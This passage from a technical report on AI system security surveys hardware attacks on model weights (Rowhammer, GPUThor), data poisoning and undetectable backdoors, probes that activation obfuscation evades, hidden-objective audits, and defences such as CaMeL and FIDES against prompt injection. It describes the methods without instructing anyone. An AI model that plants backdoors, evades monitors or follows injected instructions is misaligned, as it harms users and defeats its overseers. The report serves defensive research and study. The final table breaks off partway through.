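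TEE.fail, published that October, extended this to the DDR5 memory in current servers, with equipment that cost under $1,000. These processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. The researchers watched for repeats and worked out secret keys, including ones that sign attestation reports. An attacker with a signing key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used the attack to undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, whose security depends partly on the processor's report.

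Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' defenses. That may be reasonable for customers who mainly fear other tenants or remote intruders, but it poorly suits those who want protection from the cloud company, whose staff can open the server.

Apple's design considers attackers with physical access. Apple takes detailed images of its own servers' components during manufacture and seals the servers with a tamper switch. A device encrypts each request for only a small set of servers, and a relay hides the device's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server cannot choose whose requests it gets. For the servers at Google, Apple keeps a ledger of the hardware and requires chips from at least two independent vendors to attest to any component that could leak user data. Stealing one Intel key should therefore not be enough to break the protection,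 but an attacker who also defeated the second chip might succeed.

### When the user has only an API

Most people who use large models through a provider's API receive text without attestation. A provider could save money by serving a smaller or quantised model under the same name. Sharif, who has submitted a draft standard for model attestation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes that no production system signs individual outputs to link them to a model version. But if the weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy and compare its outputs with the API's.

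Models usually generate text partly at random, so even identical models can answer the same prompt differently. The customer therefore needs a statistical test to compare the API with the reference copy. The null hypothesis is that both produce each answer with the same probability. The test can wrongly flag an honest provider, and the customer sets the probability of this error in advance, often at 5%. The test can also miss a real substitution, and its power is the probability of detecting one.

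As an invented example, suppose the reference model answers "blue" 60% of the time when someone asks it to name a colour. If the API's true rate is *p*, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power needs about

*n* = [ (1.96 √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (0.6 − *p*) ]²

answers from the API.

| What the provider does | How often the API answers "blue" | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a different model | 50% | About 190 |
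| Serves a quantised copy | 58% | About 4,700 |
| Sends one request in ten to the different model | 59% | About 19,000 |

Quantisation defeats the test because the quantised model's answers differ only slightly from the original's. Routing also defeats it, by mixing the two models' answers. If a provider sends only a tenth of its requests to the cheaper model, the average difference shrinks to a tenth, and the customer needs about a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

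Real tests get more out of each answer by comparing whole passages over many prompts. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares answers by a measure of similarity *k*:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the API, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the reference copy, and E is the average. If the two models are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is zero apart from chance. The customer can find out how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the labels "API" and "reference" many times and recalculating the result each time.

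With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of change, including quantisation. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the released weights. A different template or a software bug can also change the answers, so this result doesn't show that 11 providers were cheating. With enough data, a test will also detect differences too small to matter. A customer who ran the test every day at a 5% false alarm rate would expect about 18 false alarms a year from an honest provider.

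A dishonest provider can try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so the customer should make the tests look like normal requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone were poor at detecting quantisation and random routing. The model's token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many providers do not reveal them.

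Customers of a closed model such as GPT or Claude have no reference copy. They can save answers from the first week and compare later ones with them, which can show that something has changed since then, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model at the start.

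## Which changes to a model escape a signature check?

The hospital has verified the developer's signature and put the 140-gigabyte model on a volume that the kernel checks block by block, but two kinds of change can still go undetected. An attacker could alter the weights after the inference program copies them into GPU memory, where neither the signature nor the hash tree protects them. The developer may also have signed a model that someone had already tampered with, in which case every hash matches.

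### Changing memory without writing to it

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row about 30 times a second or more. To read a row, the chip has to activate it, and each activation slightly disturbs the rows nearby. A program that activates the same rows many thousands of times between refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The attacking program only reads memory that belongs to it, so the page tables don't block it. Many chips track the busiest rows and refresh their neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number, and attackers have found ways to overwhelm the tracker.

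The harm depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format for weights has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits *E* and ten fraction bits *F*, and for ordinary values they represent the number

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

A weight of 0.0390625, for example, has *s* = 0, *E* = 10 and *F* = 256. A single flip could turn it into any of these:

| Bit that flips | Stored bits afterwards | Value |
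|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01010 0100000000 | 0.0390625 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 01010 0100000001 | 0.0390930 |
| First fraction bit | 0 01010 1100000000 | 0.0546875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01011 0100000000 | 0.078125 |
| Sign bit | 1 01010 0100000000 | −0.0390625 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11010 0100000000 | 2560 |

Nearly all the weights in a typical network lie between −2 and 2, and every such number has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Changing that bit to 1 multiplies a weight of 0.039 by 65,536, making it about 2,560. A neuron adds up many small products, so a weight this large dominates the sum, and the later layers pass the error on. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by less than 0.1%, which rarely matters.

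### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They attacked four memory banks, or independently working sections of a chip, for about 30 hours each and obtained eight bit flips. The same method produced none on an A100, which uses a different kind of memory called HBM, or on an RTX 3080 laptop card.

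They then tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two flips changed the highest exponent bit and two changed fraction bits. The table shows one of each.

| Model | Accuracy before | After the exponent flip | After the fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
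| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each with the flip on a different weight, but after eight attempts the models had already lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU. It also required the victim's software to use a memory manager that quickly reused freed memory, which let the attacker influence where the weights went. Lin and colleagues also tried models with 32-bit weights, but none of their flips fell on the highest exponent bit. NVIDIA's hardware partitions and its confidential mode would have prevented this version of the attack, because they keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank.

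The card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off as well. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. It would have repaired all eight flips, since each was the only one in its group. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left it off by default on cards of this kind.

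With ECC off, an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its weights. After the GPUBreach attack took over the GPU's page tables, the researchers changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights still matched their hashes, so a check that covered only the weights would have missed the change.

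### When error correction fails

NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC, and for about a year that looked sufficient. Then *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same University of Toronto group, described a much more intensive attack on the memory. With ECC off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with about 16 for GPUHammer.

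With so many flips, some fall close together. NVIDIA's error-correcting code (ECC) protects data in groups of 16 bytes, and the researchers counted 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. When they switched ECC on and attacked four banks of the A6000, the hardware detected 94 errors it could not repair. Each one made the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. An attacker could cause about one such crash an hour, which on a typical cloud machine would take away 22.7% of the GPU's working time.

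One error went undetected because three bits had flipped in the same group, and the hardware treated them as a single flip and changed a fourth bit that had been correct. The detected errors were also exploitable, because programs already running on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take control of the host machine with ECC on. The attack through the undetected error worked even with the IOMMU restricting the GPU's access to main memory, while the attack through detected errors needed the IOMMU to be off. Preparation took about four days and the attack itself under two minutes.

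The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives full control of the host machines of all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented from a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable ECC.

New guidance that NVIDIA issued in August 2026 recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research. Monitoring helps because an attack usually causes many corrected errors before it succeeds. However, the A6000's counter of corrected errors largely stops counting after a few thousand, and the card's record of retired memory rows includes only errors that the hardware detected as uncorrectable.

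The hospital's exposure therefore depends on which graphics cards it buys. Its model would fit on four A6000 cards, which are vulnerable. The researchers found no flips on the HBM-based or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. This is only partly reassuring, because the A6000 went from eight known flips to more than 100,000 per gigabyte in little over a year, without any change to the card.

### Are quantised models safer?

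An 8-bit integer has no exponent, which limits the damage from one flip. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight stored as 85 that becomes −43 when its highest bit flips. That error is large for one weight but far smaller than a factor of 65,536.

For small networks, Zhang and colleagues can prove that an attack will fail. Their tool replaces a vulnerable weight with the range of values that bit flips could give it, then calculates which outputs the network could produce for a given range of inputs. If this estimate is too loose to give an answer, the tool turns the question into an exact optimisation problem. It proved most of the ordinary networks in their benchmark safe, but these had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons, and language models are far too large for it. Each proof covers only the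 inputs and number of flips that the user specifies.

Quantised models also keep some numbers at high precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one random flip among these numbers lowered the accuracy of the image model ResNet18 by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip among the quantised weights typically had no effect. In the four language models tested, which had 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, the quantised weights made up more than 99.96% of the bits, so random flips are almost always harmless. This explains why quantisation looked like a good defence.

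An attacker can aim at the remaining 0.04%. In simulations where every chosen bit flipped, at least 81.5% of attacks on each language model reduced it to guessing within 64 flips. The most resistant model took a median of 24 flips. The attacker needs to know the model's structure but not its weights, so fine-tuning the model doesn't protect it. Two existing defences also failed. Limiting extreme values inside the network made no difference, and answering from a randomly chosen layer raised the median number of flips for ResNet18 only from four to six.

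The researchers also ran the attack on a real server, using its main memory rather than a GPU. The attack reduced the language models' scores on a four-option multiple-choice test from between 56.5% and 63.3% to a median of 25%.

This concentration could also help the defender. If the same share holds for the hospital's 40-gigabyte quantised copy, the sensitive numbers take up at most 16 megabytes. A processor that hashes two gigabytes per second could check them in 8 milliseconds, compared with 20 seconds for the whole model.

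*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which 5 to 25 well-chosen bit flips removed a model's safety restrictions. This is harder to notice than a model that suddenly answers at random, and an operator watching only for wrong answers could easily miss it.

### Checking the model while it runs

The most direct check is to hash the weights in memory at intervals and compare the results with the signed values. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that hashing 100 gigabytes on a CPU can take several minutes. The data may also have to move between the GPU and the CPU, which leaves time for the weights to change between the check and the model's next use.

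Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the model on the GPU itself, in a tree, so that the system can recheck one part without the rest. Even a GPU that reads a terabyte per second would need 0.14 seconds just to read the hospital's model once, so it could check the whole model every few minutes but not for every word of an answer. The harder problem is that an attacker who controls the GPU could report a correct hash for altered weights. Hardware attestation would prevent this, but it was still a future feature in their design.

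Other methods check only part of the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier detector that finds the most sensitive weights of a quantised network and uses a secret key to turn them into a short code. The system recomputes the code continuously and raises an alarm if it differs too much from a stored copy. This takes little computation, but it cannot show which weight changed, and it misses attacks on weights the detector did not identify as sensitive.

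Tahmasivand and colleagues test the model's behaviour instead. Their method works like this:

1. Before deployment, the operator runs a fixed test text of about 200 tokens through the model and stores the numbers that the last layer produces.
2. After the model has answered a user, but before the user sees the answer, the system runs the test again.
3. If any number differs, the system withholds the answer and finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with a stored reference.
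4. It repairs the damaged weights from a small reserve of redundant data, then generates the answer again.

The method detected more than 94% of single flips and nearly all cases with several flips. On one model with three billion weights, it caught more than 97% of 500,000 injected single flips. Checking for flips slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%, and the redundant data took up 1.9% to 5% of the model's size. Repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

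A random flip that escapes the test probably has little effect, since it didn't change the output for 200 tokens. This doesn't hold for a flip chosen by an attacker. Many models look up a separate list of numbers for each input token, so an attacker could change the list for a token that isn't in the fixed test without affecting the test's result. The exact comparison can also cause false alarms after a software update, because processors and libraries round differently.

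Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that operators could run the test less often, partly because a useful bit flip on a GPU took about 30 hours per memory bank in GPUHammer. With ECC off, GPUThor carried out its whole attack in about a minute, so an attack could now start and finish between daily or even hourly tests.

A chip could instead check each piece of data as it arrives from memory. *SILK* (2026) proposes this for accelerators that use 4-bit weights. The design stores the check values in the lowest bits of the weights themselves, adjusts other weights to compensate, and holds back results until the check has finished. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average. However, a hospital cannot add this design to the GPUs it already owns.

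The checks on weights don't cover the key-value cache, where a bit flip can affect every later request that reuses the damaged block. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block when the server stores it and invalidating corrupted blocks before reuse. A fast, simple hash is enough to detect random flips, because the attacker doesn't control enough bits to construct a matching block.

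### Changes made before signing

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts its training text better. If some of that text always follows a rare phrase with a particular kind of response, the model can learn the connection. Data poisoning means planting such text in the training data. The phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so the model behaves normally in ordinary use and in most tests. Someone with access to the finished model can get a similar result by training it further on a small set of examples or editing the weights directly.

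An attacker can backdoor a model without changing its weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in a model's computation graph, which specifies the operations the model performs and their order. A checksum of the weights still matches, so the paper recommends hashing or signing the whole graph and keeping a public registry of verified graphs. A signature over the full release would detect the backdoor only if someone added it after signing.

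Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors from two other kinds of hidden change. A poisoned model might have a consistent political bias, which ordinary tests can reveal fairly easily. It might also have a "secret loyalty", working towards an attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. They think current models are incapable of this but later ones might be capable of it. They also report a 2025 case of poisoning in which a person known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1. Users could then use that text to get around the model's safety restrictions.

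### How much poisoned text does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., October 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, as researchers used to assume. That requirement would make large models very hard to poison. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

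The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document started with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A poisoned model would produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. One hundred documents did not reliably poison the models, but 250 were enough at every size.

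| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share of it in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | About 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | About 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | About 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | About 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. The evidence only covers models with up to 13 billion weights, and leading models are much larger. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. The team found a similar pattern when it poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models to make them obey harmful requests, but teaching a model to insert subtle errors into code could require more examples. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, anyone can publish 250 web pages, so developers can't rely on the size of their training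 data to protect them.

### The proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer who suspects a backdoor cannot always find it. The paper considers a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client, and gives two constructions.

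The first adds a hidden check to any classifier. The check looks at whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. The contractor has the private key and can create such inputs at will. Anyone who finds one without the key has forged a signature. Suppose a test *T* can send the model as many inputs as it likes in a reasonable time. The theorem then says

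| P(*T* flags the altered model) − P(*T* flags the clean model) | ≤ ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the key and ε(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. In practice, no such test does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. However, the client can make queries but cannot look inside the model, where the extra check might be visible.

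In the second construction, the client can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features, which draws random numbers and then trains one layer on top of them. The contractor draws the numbers from a secretly skewed distribution and follows the rest of the method honestly. To distinguish the skewed numbers from ordinary ones, the client would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. A related result covers some networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

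If their assumptions hold, these results rule out a scanner that works on every model. They also limit what a record of the training process can prove. A contractor could show that the right program ran on the right data and still have planted the second kind of backdoor, unless the random numbers came from a source the contractor didn't control. The results don't show that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The second construction doesn't apply to large models trained in the usual way, and poisoned text plants a much cruder backdoor than a contractor with a cryptographic key could.

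The proof is about detecting backdoors, not removing them. The paper also discusses ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, such as adding random noise to each input. Safety training is less dependable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, and standard safety training failed to remove them.

### Searching language models for backdoors

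*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then tries fragments of that text as possible triggers and looks for characteristic changes in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. This method requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

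Microsoft tested the method on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and reported a low rate of false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when it produces open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so customers who only have API access cannot use it. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that require two triggers at once, for example a certain kind of code and a particular company's name. A search that tries one fragment at a time could miss these.

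Another approach looks at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from a few general question-and-answer pairs about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe then separated triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. But Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself, and they may have been unusually easy to detect. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) shows that attackers can optimise against such a monitor. In one test, the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 100% to zero. A probe also gives a warning only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm during operation than as a test before release.

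Auditors can also look for hidden goals in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not. The experiment tested the teams' skill on a single model known to have a hidden goal, so it gives no false alarm rate.

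*AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. An AI agent audited them with different sets of tools and did best with those that used other models to generate many varied prompts. Tools for examining activations sometimes helped, but were less effective overall. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results. The audits were also harder when the models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess, and a competent attacker would probably train a model this way.

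### What an operating system could do with the result

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models on a hub have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 90% of them but also flags 1% of clean models. It would flag 90 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so about one warning in 12 would be correct. An operating system that deleted every flagged model would mostly delete clean ones. The evidence from memory checks is much stronger, so the system can respond to it automatically.

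| Result | Strength of the evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the weights in memory is wrong | Very strong | Stop the model and reload it from the verified volume |
| A fixed test gives different numbers | Strong, unless the software or hardware has changed | Hold the answer, reload the model and repeat the test |
| Corrected memory errors suddenly increase | Moderate, since hardware also fails by itself | Stop sharing the GPU and check the weights |
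| A scanner reports a possible trigger | Weak until somebody confirms it | Keep the model away from sensitive data while a person investigates |
| A scanner finds nothing | Weak | Leave the model's permissions as they are |

The system would also have to tie each scan result to the hash of the exact release scanned, because the result wouldn't cover a fine-tuned or quantised copy.

Banerjee and Aarne include AI control, an approach that assumes nobody can be certain a model is clean and tries to block harmful actions as they happen. An operating system is well placed to help, because it can deny a backdoored model access to a file or a network address without knowing about the backdoor. Denying access gives little protection when the harm is in work that the user asked for, such as when a backdoored coding agent adds a subtle security flaw to a program it is supposed to edit.

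## How can a system track the trust and secrecy of data that passes through a model?

Information-flow control adds a rule that the access matrix lacked, against sending the user's calendar to a stranger's website. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as programs use the data, and checks it before the data goes anywhere.

### Labels and how they combine

The method goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. A secrecy label records who may read the data and, in the simplest version, is either "public" or "private". An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written or changed the data.

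When a program combines several pieces of data, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. A summary of a public web page and a private calendar is therefore private, and if the page is untrusted, so is the summary. Denning's operation for combining labels is the join, written ⊔:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input *n*)

A lattice is a set of labels ordered by strictness, in which any two labels have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. The lattice here has four labels, from "trusted, public", the least strict, to "untrusted, private", the strictest. "Trusted, private" and "untrusted, public" lie between them, and neither is stricter than the other.

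A secrecy label can also list the permitted readers. The join of several such labels keeps only the names that appear on every list. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both.

### Why earlier systems did not spread

Several research operating systems of the 2000s enforced such labels on ordinary programs. Asbestos and HiStar had their own kernels, so users would have had to replace their existing operating system. Flume ran on Linux. But as Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh*, Flume made its decisions when a program read its inputs, so a process with an open public network connection could not read a confidential file, even if it never used the connection.

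Developers also had to reorganise their programs. A mail server that handles everyone's messages in one process soon carries everyone's labels, and then it can't send anything to anyone. Language models have the same problem, but it is worse because a developer can't divide the inside of a model into separate processes as they could a mail server.

### How labels pile up

Suppose a user going to a conference asks the assistant to email the organiser with a day when the user could give a talk. The user wrote every calendar entry, so the calendar is trusted. The system allows an outgoing message if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read everything in it.

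| Step | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the request | Context is trusted, public |
| 2 | Reads the conference's web page | Context is untrusted, public |
| 3 | Reads the calendar | Context is untrusted, private |
| 4 | Tries to email the organiser | The system refuses |
| 5 | Saves its notes to a file | File is untrusted, private |
| 6 | Opens the notes the next day, in a new conversation, to find the venue's address | New context is untrusted, private |
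| 7 | Copies the address into a travel plan | Travel plan is untrusted, private |
| 8 | Reads the travel plan a week later and tries to ask a hotel about rooms | The system refuses |

The refusal in step 4 is reasonable because text on the web page could have told the assistant to send the whole calendar. Without step 2, the email would have gone out, because only the user's request could have led to it. This rule, which researchers call robust declassification, allows private data to leave only when no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

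The refusal in step 8 protects nothing, because the venue's address was already public. The system refused only because the address had passed through a context that also contained the calendar. The join never makes a label less strict, so after a few weeks almost every file the assistant has touched is labelled untrusted and private, and the labels no longer distinguish one file from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. It occurs because nobody has a reliable way to tell which inputs a model used, so the system has to assume the model used all of them.

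### CaMeL fixes the plan before anyone reads the data

Keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses actions can slow the explosion. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two models. A privileged model has the tools and never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. The system stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables that the privileged model can refer to without receiving their contents.

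This stops an attacker from adding a step to the plan, but not from changing the data the plan uses. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison discusses an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the privileged model then sends the document there.

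DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds labels to the two models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, a request goes through these steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the meeting notes and keeps the text in a variable.
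3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The answer has to fit a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

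A policy for sending files might require that the recipient be one of the document's permitted readers. Bob is, so the plan works with his real address, but it fails with the attacker's. The system can then ask the user whether to go ahead. (CaMeL calls its tags "capabilities", but they describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which give a program access to something.)

The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it could be a small model running on the user's own computer. The company that runs the planner would then see the request but none of the mail.

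CaMeL checks a call only when the plan reaches it, so earlier steps may already have cost money or changed something. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it starts. Their software turns the plan's code into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never cut a computer off from the network without approval". If it finds one, it shows that path to the planning model, which can write a better plan.

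### FIDES lets the planner look, at a price

A plan written in advance works badly when the task depends on what the data contains. If the user says "do the things on the to-do list in Maria's email", the planner can't list the steps without reading the email. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead:

1. The planning model starts with the user's request in a trusted, public context.
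2. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field's label would make the context stricter, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might see an email's date but not its text.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. The answer goes into a new variable.
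4. If the planner has to read the text to choose its next step, it can open the variable. From then on, the context carries that variable's label too.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels of the context and the arguments against the tool's policy. A messaging tool might require a trusted context and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text as the message.

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
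| What the planning model sees | The request and the list of tools | Also any result that doesn't make its context stricter, and any variable it opens |
| Where untrusted text stays | In the interpreter's variables and the quarantined model | In the planner's variables and the quarantined model, unless the planner opens a variable |
| What the system checks before a tool call | The arguments and their tags | The labels of the context and the arguments |
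| What happens if the next step depends on hidden text | The program can follow only branches that the planner wrote in advance | The planner can read the text but may lose permission for later actions |

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the arrangement in another way, by letting the second model use tools and restricting them only after that model has read untrusted data.

### Security and task completion

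Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none on FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks with the checks on, but the researchers excluded cases in which the system had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack only changed some text.

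An ordinary agent with the same labels and checks also stopped every attack. The advantage of FIDES is that it usually gets more work done under those checks, as the percentage of completed tasks shows:

| GPT-4o, no attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
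| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The travel tasks are the exception because the policies allowed many travel tools in an untrusted context, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like this are unfair to labels. In practice, a cautious agent without labels has to ask the user before every action that matters, while an agent with labels has to ask only when a check fails. They counted those requests, and they also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. These are their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

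| Agent | Tasks completed without asking the user | Tasks completed with any number of approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks on its own as the ordinary agent did with 52 approvals. Much of the apparent burden of labels therefore came from planners that lacked information about the rules.

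Results for CaMeL vary more. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar defence, DRIFT, with several small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. With these defences, the models completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the tasks.

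### Labels on files and commands

CaMeL and FIDES track data through tools whose effects are known in advance, such as "send email". A shell command is harder because it can start other programs, and nobody can tell from its text which files those will open. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, a Linux shell for agents that watches what each command does and labels it accordingly. (Some proposed agent kernels would include similar tracking.)

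Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox. A monitor in the kernel records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every server it contacts. Flowsh joins the labels of these files and servers with the label of the agent's context. It checks each network request before sending it, because a sent request can't be undone. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows it and otherwise asks the user. It stores each file's label with the file, so the label survives a restart.

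The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. They also ran attacks in which they assumed that the attacker controls everything the model writes once hostile text reaches it, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists. None of 40 attacks succeeded without any approvals, while all 51 succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything.

| Data the task requires | Runs completed without approvals | Runs completed with approvals |
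|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
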